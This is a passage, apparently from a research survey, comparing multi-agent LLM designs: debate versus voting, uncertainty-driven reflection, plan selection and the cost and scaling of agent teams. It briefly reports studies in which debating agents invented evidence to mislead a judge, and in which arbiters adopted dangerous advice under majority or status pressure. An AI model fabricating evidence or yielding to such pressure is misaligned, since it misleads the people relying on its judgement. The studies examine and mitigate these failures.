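Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study failures of this kind in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*. For example, an agent's searches may all return valid results, but none of the pages contain the fact it needs. The paper distinguishes between how feasible a plan seems given what the agent has learned so far and how feasible it would seem to someone who knew all the facts. An agent that overlooks this difference may repeat the same sort of search until it runs out of steps.

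Their system, EPC-AW, tries to detect the difference by comparing the views of three agents with different memories. The planner remembers the steps that failed to deliver what the plan needed, the diagnoser remembers those that succeeded, and the executor remembers everything. All three share the evidence verified so far. In each round, the planner proposes nine possible next steps. Each agent rates their feasibility from 1 to 5 and predicts how the other two would rate them. For each candidate, the system calculates

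log(own rating) − log(average predicted rating),

averages this over the three agents, and chooses the candidate with the highest result.

The formula favours plans that the agents like better than they expect the others to. A plan scores 0 if all three agents rate it 5 and expect the others to do the same. A plan that they all rate 3 but expect the others to rate 2 scores 0.41, so the system would choose it over the first. The formula does not measure whether a plan's ratings remain stable when the available information changes, although the paper describes it that way. The agents' predictions of each other's ratings also contain no new information, because each agent makes them from its own memory and a description of the other agent's role.

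When the selected plan differs from the one the planner preferred, the diagnoser writes a short warning into the planner's memory. In one case, the planner kept searching for a complete list of the whistleblowers at the blood-testing company Theranos and their links to senior US officials. No source had such a list. The diagnoser warned the planner not to assume that it could obtain this kind of information, and to aim for something it could verify. The planner then looked up the confirmed whistleblowers and answered the question.

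With Qwen3-Coder-30B, EPC-AW raised average accuracy on six question sets from 36.5% to 46.3%. Accuracy was 39.4% when the agent diagnosed and rewrote a doubtful plan, and 41.6% when it went back to an earlier step. The table shows how much each part of EPC-AW contributed on four of the sets.

| Version | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, no selection or warnings | 45.9% | 40.0% | 51.3% | 10.2% |
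| Selection by the formula, no warnings | 46.7% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 10.2% |
| Selection by average rating, with warnings | 56.3% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 11.6% |
| Selection by the formula, with warnings | 58.1% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 15.2% |

Selecting by the formula helped little or not at all on its own, and it lowered accuracy on 2Wiki and HotpotQA. The large gains appeared only with the warnings. With the warnings, a simple average of the ratings did about as well as the formula on Bamboogle and 2Wiki, though the formula was clearly better on HotpotQA. So remembering what went wrong probably matters more than comparing ratings, at least on some tasks.

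EPC-AW uses about twice as many tokens as the basic system, but it adds little delay because the agents can rate the candidates in parallel. A model call took about 3 seconds in these tests, compared with 80 for a web search.

### Keeping doubts in memory

EPC-AW saves a warning when the ratings point to a different plan, whereas Agentic UQ (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*) saves the agent's doubts at every step. The model states its confidence in each action and explains what it is unsure about. Both statements stay in its context, so it can take them into account in later steps.

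If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent doesn't act. Instead, the system gives the model its own explanation and asks for a new answer that addresses the concerns. It does this three times in parallel, adds up the confidence for each proposed action, and divides each total by three. If two answers propose going to the shelf, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.80, and one proposes staying at the desk, with 0.95, the shelf wins by 0.55 to 0.32. If the winner is still below the threshold and the model has been given only its last five steps, the system loads the full history and tries again.

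| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Majority vote over six samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the gain came from reflection. Just keeping the doubts in memory added about two points. A majority vote that ignored confidence also achieved more than half of the improvement. With 140 tasks in each set, it solved only seven or eight fewer than the full method. On a set of research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.97 out of 100 with Agentic UQ and 50.62 in the same research system without it. Agentic UQ gained little on some benchmarks in the independent comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier.

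Agentic UQ solved an additional 14.3% of the tasks but failed on 3.6% that the ordinary agent had solved. It therefore fixed 39% of the ordinary agent's failures and turned 6% of its successes into failures. By the formula of Vasudev and colleagues, it would be worth using on any agent that fails more than about 13% of the time, ignoring costs.

The amount of extra computation depends heavily on the threshold, because the model's stated confidence scores are close together. In one test, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 36% to 77%, while the success rate rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. Zhang and colleagues put overall token use on ALFWorld at about 1.4 times as much per run, with the increase partly offset by fewer long attempts that had little chance of success.

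Reflection usually raised the model's confidence, often more in failed runs than in successful ones. Successful runs tended to start with high confidence, which left less room for an increase. But Zhang and colleagues also describe "delusional confirmation", in which the model starts with justified doubts, generates a plausible answer to them, and becomes confident in a plan that doesn't work.

### New evidence or new wording

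Two examples show the difference between a rewrite that leads to evidence and one that only sounds better. In ALFWorld, an agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It had found the bowl on a desk but not the lamp, and was about to look at the desk again. In its explanation, the agent noted that it had already looked there, so the system had it reconsider, and it went to a shelf instead. It then found the lamp on a dresser and finished within ten actions. The ordinary agent kept picking up the bowl and putting it down until it ran out of steps.

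The other example is a research plan about the spending of elderly people in Japan. The model's first plan had four topics and a confidence of 0.88, below the threshold of 0.95. After reflection, the plan had nine topics, named the official sources for population figures, and had a confidence of 0.96. The system had not yet run any searches, so the plan passed the threshold only because the model that wrote it judged the new version more favourably. The new plan may well have been better, and its searches could find evidence that the old ones would have missed.

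Rewriting can also help without a new observation if it makes the planner use an earlier one it had missed. In one of Seo and colleagues' cases, the planner was going to search a bedroom again for a missing loaf of bread. The composer turned "the bread is in the bedroom" into an explicit assumption, and the evaluator rated it unlikely because the log showed that the agent had already searched there. The agent went to the unexplored kitchen instead.

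When a planner's confidence rises after it rewrites a plan, it can check whether the increase came from a tool result, a reply from a person, or an earlier observation that the plan had ignored. Suppose a planner merging customer records replaces "match by email address" with "match by verified customer identity, using email as the primary key", and its confidence rises from 80% to 95%. If it hasn't opened an order history or found anything relevant in its notes, it should still use 80% when deciding whether to keep a copy.

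## What debate between agents does to their answers

A debate between agents can make the planner more confident without adding any evidence, for example when one agent switches to the other's answer. Rewriting a plan can have the same effect.

### One debate, round by round

Suppose the planner puts the matching question to five agents. They answer separately, and three accept the email rule while two reject it. The planner could take a majority vote now. In a debate, the program first copies all five answers, with their reasoning, into every agent's next prompt and has each agent revise its own answer. If one of the two dissenters now accepts the rule, the next round starts with a four-to-one split. After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes a vote.

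A debate therefore combines several independent answers with an exchange between the agents. To measure the effect of each, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also took a vote on the agents' first answers, before any agent had read another's. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, both small models, on seven sets of questions. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the 14 pairs of model and question set, and the average over all 14.

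| Questions and model | One answer | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen | 0.814 | 0.990 | 0.760 | 0.670 |
| School mathematics, Llama | 0.739 | 0.873 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Formal logic, Qwen | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.556 | 0.476 |
| Common sense, Qwen | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Average of 14 pairs | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

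*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses these averages to show how comparing debate only with a single answer can mislead. Voting without debate scored 7.6 points higher than a single answer, and two rounds of debate then lowered the score by 3.1 points. The remaining 4.5-point gain looks like a benefit of debating, although it came from the vote.

Nearly all of that loss came from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other ten pairs, two rounds of debate and the vote had almost the same average, with debate ahead on six pairs and behind on three. The average also depended on the layout. When a central agent combined the answers in each round, the average after two rounds was 0.632, lower than for a single answer.

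Some earlier reports of gains from debate may come from how programs extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older extraction method on school mathematics, Qwen's debate appeared to score higher than the vote, 0.753 to 0.670. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored higher, 0.940 to 0.887.

### Why the exchange can cancel out

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of debate. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading the others' answers and its own, it adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

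Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It is one of five identical agents, so on average three of the five answers it reads are right. The weights then become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In a lucky round all five answers are right and the figure rises to 80%, while in an unlucky round with only one right answer it falls to 40%. In general, if the weights add up to S, the share on the right answer is p, and the agent reads n answers, the expected new share is

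(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. In this model, debate can help or hurt an agent's answer to a particular question, but it doesn't change any agent's average accuracy over many questions.

The proof requires that the agents whose answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as that agent. This holds when all the agents start from the same beliefs and everyone reads everyone. The model also assumes a fixed list of possible answers and counts every answer as one vote, however good the argument for it. So it leaves out the usual reason given for debate, that a good argument should count for more than a bad one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that interaction can beat a vote under other assumptions,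 including that a correct answer is present at the start.

The martingale concerns each agent's accuracy, but the planner uses the group's majority vote, which can become less accurate even if no agent does. With two possible answers and five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of the model debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five have read the same answers and tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the vote's accuracy to 66.7%. If the agents always agreed after debating, the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

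To test the model, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' average accuracy over five rounds. It hardly changed on most question sets. On medical questions, for example, Qwen's accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.81. But on formal logic it fell in every round, from 0.494 to 0.405. In a more direct test on formal logic, they reran the next round of a debate five times from the same point, and the average accuracy stayed within about two points of its previous value.

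These series appear to start after the first exchange, and most of the change may happen during that exchange. Qwen got 81% of the arithmetic questions right when it answered alone but 54% in the first round of the series. On school mathematics the figures were 87% and 77%. Badly formatted answers may explain some of the fall, but under a martingale, we would expect no fall.

Debate had smaller effects on stronger models. With three GPT-4 agents, two rounds of debate scored within about a point of the vote on all four question sets.

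### When a round lowers accuracy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi takes a different approach and counts how many answers change in each direction. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round. Suppose a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. After the round, the share of right agents is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

so the change is a(1 − p) − bp. This is negative when

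p > a / (a + b).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75% accuracy. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, because in every 100 answers the debate corrects 12 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones. Agents that start at 90% fall to 84%, because the debate corrects only 3 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%.

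Vasudev and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to interrupting an agent. Under this arithmetic, a debate can be three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one and still lower the accuracy of a team that is already accurate. Consistent with this, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that debate tended to help more on question sets where the model was less accurate.

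The formula assumes that a and b don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is unlikely if agents tend to follow a majority. Both rates vary between tasks, so a developer would have to measure them, for example by recording every agent's answer before and after a round of debate on questions with known answers.

Even a debate that makes each agent more accurate may do worse than a vote. In the example where agents start at 60% accuracy, one round of debate raises each agent to 66%. If the agents then all agree, the group is also right 66% of the time, while a vote on five independent first answers would have been right 68.3% of the time.

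### Shared and divided evidence

If all the agents have read the same material, their messages can't add information about the answer that the material lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this, but also explains that a model may not have made full use of the material the first time, so more computation can help. That computation could equally go into more independent samples or longer reasoning instead of debate.

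Debate can help if the agents know different things, make different kinds of mistakes, or have access to an outside check. If a check let through every correct revision but only one in ten of the wrong ones, b in the earlier example would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and the threshold would rise from 75% to about 97%. In the merger, the check could be a query for different names under one email address, run before an agent may switch to the email rule.

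The two agents in the merger do have different evidence, since one read the accounts and the other the order histories. This is the situation in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks by Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that one town has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that another has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a school on a hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

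- the river is just below the bridge
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel
- a massive fire is blocking the truck

The hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice, but no agent can work this out alone. For instance, an agent can rule out the bridge only if it combines the facts about the river level and the dam.

Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents mostly discussed what everyone already knew, although they could use the other facts once someone mentioned them. Larger groups did worse. Structured communication improved the results substantially.

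The agents had no warning that their information differed, and Li and colleagues kept only the generated tasks that separate GPT-4.1 agents nearly always failed without the full facts. The 30.1% therefore doesn't show how often ordinary teams fail. On three of the tasks, discussion raised accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 12.5% to 38.5% for groups of people.

An improvement after a discussion doesn't prove that the agents used each other's evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama-3.1-8B four shared facts that favoured a wrong option, and gave each copy two of six further facts that favoured the right one. The copies chose the right option 7.7% of the time by voting and 18.2% of the time by debating. But in a placebo debate, where the messages came from discussions of other questions, they chose it 24.8% of the time, about the same as guessing among the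 four options. The comparison isn't exact, because the placebo debate used about 50% more tokens and the options had the same names in every question.

The records suggest that the real debate did worse because its messages often left out private facts and mostly held agents to an answer that the shared facts had already suggested. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of the questions, while one agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. When an agent's four peers named the wrong option, the agent moved away from it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time in the placebo.

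For the merger, the planner could have each agent report what it found before stating a conclusion. Giving one agent both the accounts and the order histories may work better, if both fit in its context.

### Designs that do better

Several researchers have tried to make debate favor right answers. Choi and colleagues had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. For Qwen, this raised the average score after five rounds from 0.708 to 0.752, still below the 0.769 achieved by voting. When they locked in every right answer as soon as it appeared, which requires already knowing the answers, the average was 0.829. So the agents often had the right answer at some point and then abandoned it or failed to adopt it.

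Zhu and colleagues changed both the agents' starting answers and the way they debated. They first sampled ten answers and chose five that differed as much as possible. The chance that at least one starting answer was correct rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. But final accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, was only about one point higher than with a majority vote, because agents don't always choose the correct answer when it is among those they debate.

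They also trained the agents to state calibrated confidence and to take the others' confidence into account. In the model with weights, the agents' beliefs are then no longer a martingale. If three right answers count 1.2 each because the agents giving them are more confident, and two wrong ones count 0.8 each, the agent that started at 60% moves to about 65%. With both changes, debate scored higher than the vote by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The vote apparently used the untrained models, so some of the gain may come from the training itself. Agents with similar training but no reward for good confidence scored 2.0 points lower for Qwen and 0.9 lower for Llama. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that training agents to criticise answers well can also make their beliefs drift upward.

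Using different models may also help by widening the range of solutions the agents can reach. According to *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), copies of one model can persuade each other to agree without widening that range, whereas a different model may contribute something the copies would not have found.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested debates between pairs of different models. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 debated on two benchmarks without confidence scores. When only one of them started with the right answer, fewer than half the debates ended with both right. Adding calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy in almost every comparison. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the scores raised the accuracy of debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B from 78.3% to 83.3%, but Llama alone scored 82.0%. On a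 set of long calculations, Phi-4's best debate with GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8%, lower than the 76.0% Phi-4 scored alone.

These tests also used confidence to break ties. When the two models still disagreed at the end of the debate, the system took the more confident answer if confidence was available and chose at random otherwise. The tie-break can't explain all of the gain, because the individual models also became more accurate. But a planner with two calibrated agents could use the same tie-break without a debate.

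The instructions given to the agents also matter. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. In competitive debates, each agent argued for an assigned side before a judge. In consensus-seeking debates, the agents tried to agree. In collaborative debates, each agent supplied evidence the other had missed, accepted good points and looked for weaknesses in its own claims, while a program checked that the agents' quotations matched the source.

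The scores are F2, averaged over ten runs. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every error than to avoiding false alarms.

| Pair of models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
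| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The first model in each pair was also the judge in designs that needed one. Competitive debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, which misled the judge. In consensus-seeking debates, a strong agent often gave up a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. Collaborative debate did better than the other designs in every row, but it beat the better model alone by at most 2.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini would have done better alone than with Mistral, a much weaker partner.

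Error detection suits this approach because one agent can point to a specific mistake and the other can check it. The matching question is similar, because an agent that has found two different names under one email address can quote both records, and the planner can look them up.

### When debate spreads a bad answer

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debates among five copies of one model ended with all five agreeing on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions. Five independent answers were unanimous and wrong on 2.4%. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but a planner that treats unanimity as strong evidence would be misled about seven times as often after a debate.

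Debate can also spread a bad answer when some agents argue for it confidently or have an impressive title. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 100 questions with search results that mixed safe and dangerous advice. For each question, they kept the overall evidence the same but varied which agents received the dangerous material, the agents' status and how certain they sounded. After three phases of debate, a separate arbiter that also had the evidence made the decision. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted the dangerous advice when all the agents ran on one DeepSeek model.

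| Condition | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent argues for the dangerous advice | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Most agents argue for it | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for it | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Its supporters sound certain, its opponents hesitant | 33% | 100% | 0% |

The same model never adopted the dangerous advice when it read the evidence alone. Three other models, including GPT-4o, adopted the advice at rates of 87% to 100% in their worst conditions. Because Mao and colleagues assigned the dangerous roles, the results show how the arbiter responds to a lopsided debate, not how often one would arise by itself. But such a debate can arise without an attacker whenever more agents have read the accounts than the order histories.

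The safeguards required the arbiter to first write down a decision based on the evidence alone. The system then removed names, titles and expressions of certainty from the debate, and the arbiter could change its decision only if the debate produced evidence it had not considered. These steps took two extra model calls. The early decision accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the arbiter still adopted the dangerous advice in up to 16% of cases, compared with 5% for the full system in the same test.

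Before reading a debate about the email rule, a planner can likewise write down the conclusion that the account records and order histories support. It then changes that conclusion only if the debate reveals a record it had missed.

### From questions to plans

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate up to July 2025 and found that general knowledge and reasoning was the most common subject. In most designs, every agent read every other agent's full message, and a vote then decided the answer. Researchers seemed to have adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. Choi and colleagues ran only one open-ended test, on 30 news summaries, and found that debate hardly changed how much the best summary's wording overlapped with a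 reference summary. Zhu and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended tasks.

Voting on plans is harder, because two good plans for the merger will rarely be identical. Agents can also combine plans. If one proposes testing the rule on a sample and another proposes keeping a copy, they may read each other's proposals and produce a new plan with both steps. The martingale model can't represent this, because its list of possible answers never grows. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a debate about plans to fail, but the experiments don't show that one would succeed either.

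The counting argument carries over more easily, since it requires only that someone can say whether a plan was right. But accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, and in a plan they seldom are. Take the debate that corrects 12 plans in 100 and spoils 6. Suppose that, in the merger's invented figures, each corrected plan had needlessly used the slower matching method, so the correction raises its value from 60 to 100. Suppose that each spoiled plan had rightly used the slower method and now merges under a wrong email rule without a copy, so its value falls from 60 to −400. Accuracy rises by six points, but the average value of a plan changes by

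0.12 × 40 − 0.06 × 460 = −22.8.

If every plan has to keep a copy, a wrong merge is worth −20 before deducting anything for the copy, and each spoiled plan loses only 80. The gains and losses from the same changes of answer then cancel (0.12 × 40 − 0.06 × 80 = 0).

The results on divided evidence and social pressure probably apply best to planners, because planners often give their agents different material and different roles. The evacuation task is close to a planning decision, although it offers three fixed options and nobody has to carry out the choice. In a real plan, an agent could send someone to look at the bridge and report back, which would give everyone in the debate new information.

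## What extra agents cost in tokens, time and errors

If three agents answer the matching question and then debate for one round, they make six model calls. These calls use more tokens than six separate answers because each agent also reads the other two agents' answers in the debate round.

### Counting tokens and money

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate answers the same tokens would buy. Let one separate answer use c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of output. If K agents debate for T rounds, counting the first answers as round one, and each agent reads the other K − 1 messages from the previous round, the debate uses

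KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

tokens. Dividing by c + ℓ gives the equivalent number of separate answers:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ) is the output's share of the tokens in one separate answer. For K = 3, T = 2 and r = 0.5, this is 6 + 3 = 9. The fair comparison for this debate is therefore a vote of nine agents, even though only three took part.

The number grows quickly with the size of the team. With the same r, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 35 separate answers, or 52.5 if every agent rereads all messages from earlier rounds. Real debates may use fewer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, five agents debating for three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 separate answers.

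The cost is not proportional to the number of tokens, because providers usually charge more for output than for input, and the agents read each other's messages as input. If output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens, the three-agent debate costs as much as seven separate answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording six quantities for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate samples, and calls to outside tools. Adding them up would make little sense, since a team can use less of one and more of another than a single agent does.

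### Adding up the time

Time can mean the sum of all the calls or the wait for the result. Suppose one agent needs 4 minutes to read the account records, 6 for the order histories, 5 for the customers' support messages and 1 to reach a conclusion. It takes 16 minutes by either measure. Now suppose the planner spends 1 minute writing instructions for three agents, which read in parallel, and 2 minutes combining their reports. The calls add up to 18 minutes, but the wait is only 1 + 6 + 2 = 9. Reading the account records faster would not shorten the wait, because the order histories take longest. If the agent reading the order histories couldn't start until the account records were finished, the wait would rise to 13 minutes.

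The vote of nine is also faster than the debate that uses the same number of tokens, because its answers can all be generated in parallel.

Agents that build parts of the same thing save less time, because someone has to fit the parts together. *CooperBench* (2026) tests agents on programming tasks that combine two features, and a task passes only if both features work in one merged program. It found that cooperating agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. Later CooperBench runs also recorded the time taken.

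| Set-up | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents build one each, sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Team with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| The same team without its protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

Working in parallel saved 24 seconds, or 10%, whereas a perfect split would have saved half the time. The structured teams passed more tasks than the single agent but took longer.

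Research is easier to divide. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), quoted by Willison, reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. In one task, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the search, while the single agent failed using slow, sequential searches.

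That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a team, since the team probably used far more tokens. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The same article reports that research time on complex queries fell by 90% with three to five subagents running in parallel. Five agents sharing a fixed amount of work can reduce the wait by at most 80%, so something else must have helped, perhaps each subagent running several searches at once. All these figures are from mid-2025, and the ratios may differ for newer models.

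### The same tasks with five structures

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of team structure from the effects of the model, the prompt and the tools. Their 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 260 configurations. Nine models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked alone and in each of the four team layouts described at the start: independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid. The study used six sets of tasks, but one model was no longer available for two of them. The teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the layout required one.

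The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gives the detailed results, and its headline figures match those in the journal abstract. The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
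| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

These are relative changes, so +80.8% means success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all tasks and team layouts was −0.3%, but the results varied so much that this average is not very informative.

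Judging from the logs, the two extremes may differ so much because financial analysis divides into useful separate tasks and crafting a simple item does not. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns, looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations.

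Extra agents also needed many more turns.

| Structure | Average success | Turns per task | Extra turns | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues call the extra turns "overhead", but the number of turns is only a rough guide to tokens or money. They say they gave every system the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. The systems can't all have used the same number of tokens in total, though, because the single agent and the centralised team had almost the same success rate, yet the single agent had about three times as many successes per token.

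People building agent teams sometimes try to save money by using a strong model as the planner and cheaper models as the subagents. In a small test on web research, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents scored slightly higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. The gap was 2 to 5 points on 100 tasks for models from all three developers, which is small enough that it could be chance.

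### The 45% threshold

In one regression, the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single-agent success rate rises, and reaches zero when a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). The journal version presents the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

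This caution is justified. When Kim and colleagues allowed for the correlation between results on the same set of tasks, the p-value for the shrinking benefit rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The preprint describes the threshold effect as robust, but the coefficient that passed the stricter test shows only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent also does better. The 16 test cases used 20 tasks each, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on every success rate. Some of the averages also don't fit the threshold effect. Decentralised teams helped on office tasks, where one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams did harm on command-line tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

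Three newer models fit the rule better. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded 36% of the time alone and 50% with its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Flash 34% and 48%.

The regression explains a modest share of the variation between configurations. Its cross-validated R², the share it explains in configurations left out of the fit, is 0.373. A much simpler version that uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinate added very little. The January 2026 version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which covered 180 configurations and four sets of tasks, reported an R² of 0.513.

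The regression is better at ranking structures than at predicting success rates. It picked the best structure for 87% of the left-out configurations. But for each of the three newer models, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, and a centralised or decentralised team did better.

For a planner, the useful part is probably the advice to measure how well one agent does before adding more.

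### What "17 times the errors" means

The error amplification figures of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong. They are not ratios of failure rates. Going by the average success rates, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent (63.0% against 53.4%), and centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent.

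The independent teams also had no checks. The program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result is weak evidence about majority voting, the more usual way to combine independent answers.

A single agent left out something it had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% for independent teams but 8.3% for centralised ones, where an orchestrator combined the agents' work. Teams also made errors that a single agent can't make, such as misreading a message or giving two agents the same job. These occurred in 1.8% of cases for centralised teams and 12.4% for hybrid teams, which had the most links between agents.

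In the regression, error amplification had no significant direct effect on performance (p = 0.658). Its interaction with single-agent success was significant even under the stricter test (p = 0.030), which suggests that structures that amplify errors hurt performance more on tasks where one agent already does well. But Kim and colleagues used only one value of error amplification for each of the five structures, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of spreading errors from other differences between the structures.

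### Equal budgets for thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the budget more directly by limiting thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent received the whole budget, while a team divided it among its agents. The questions required several linked facts, and the models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

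| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

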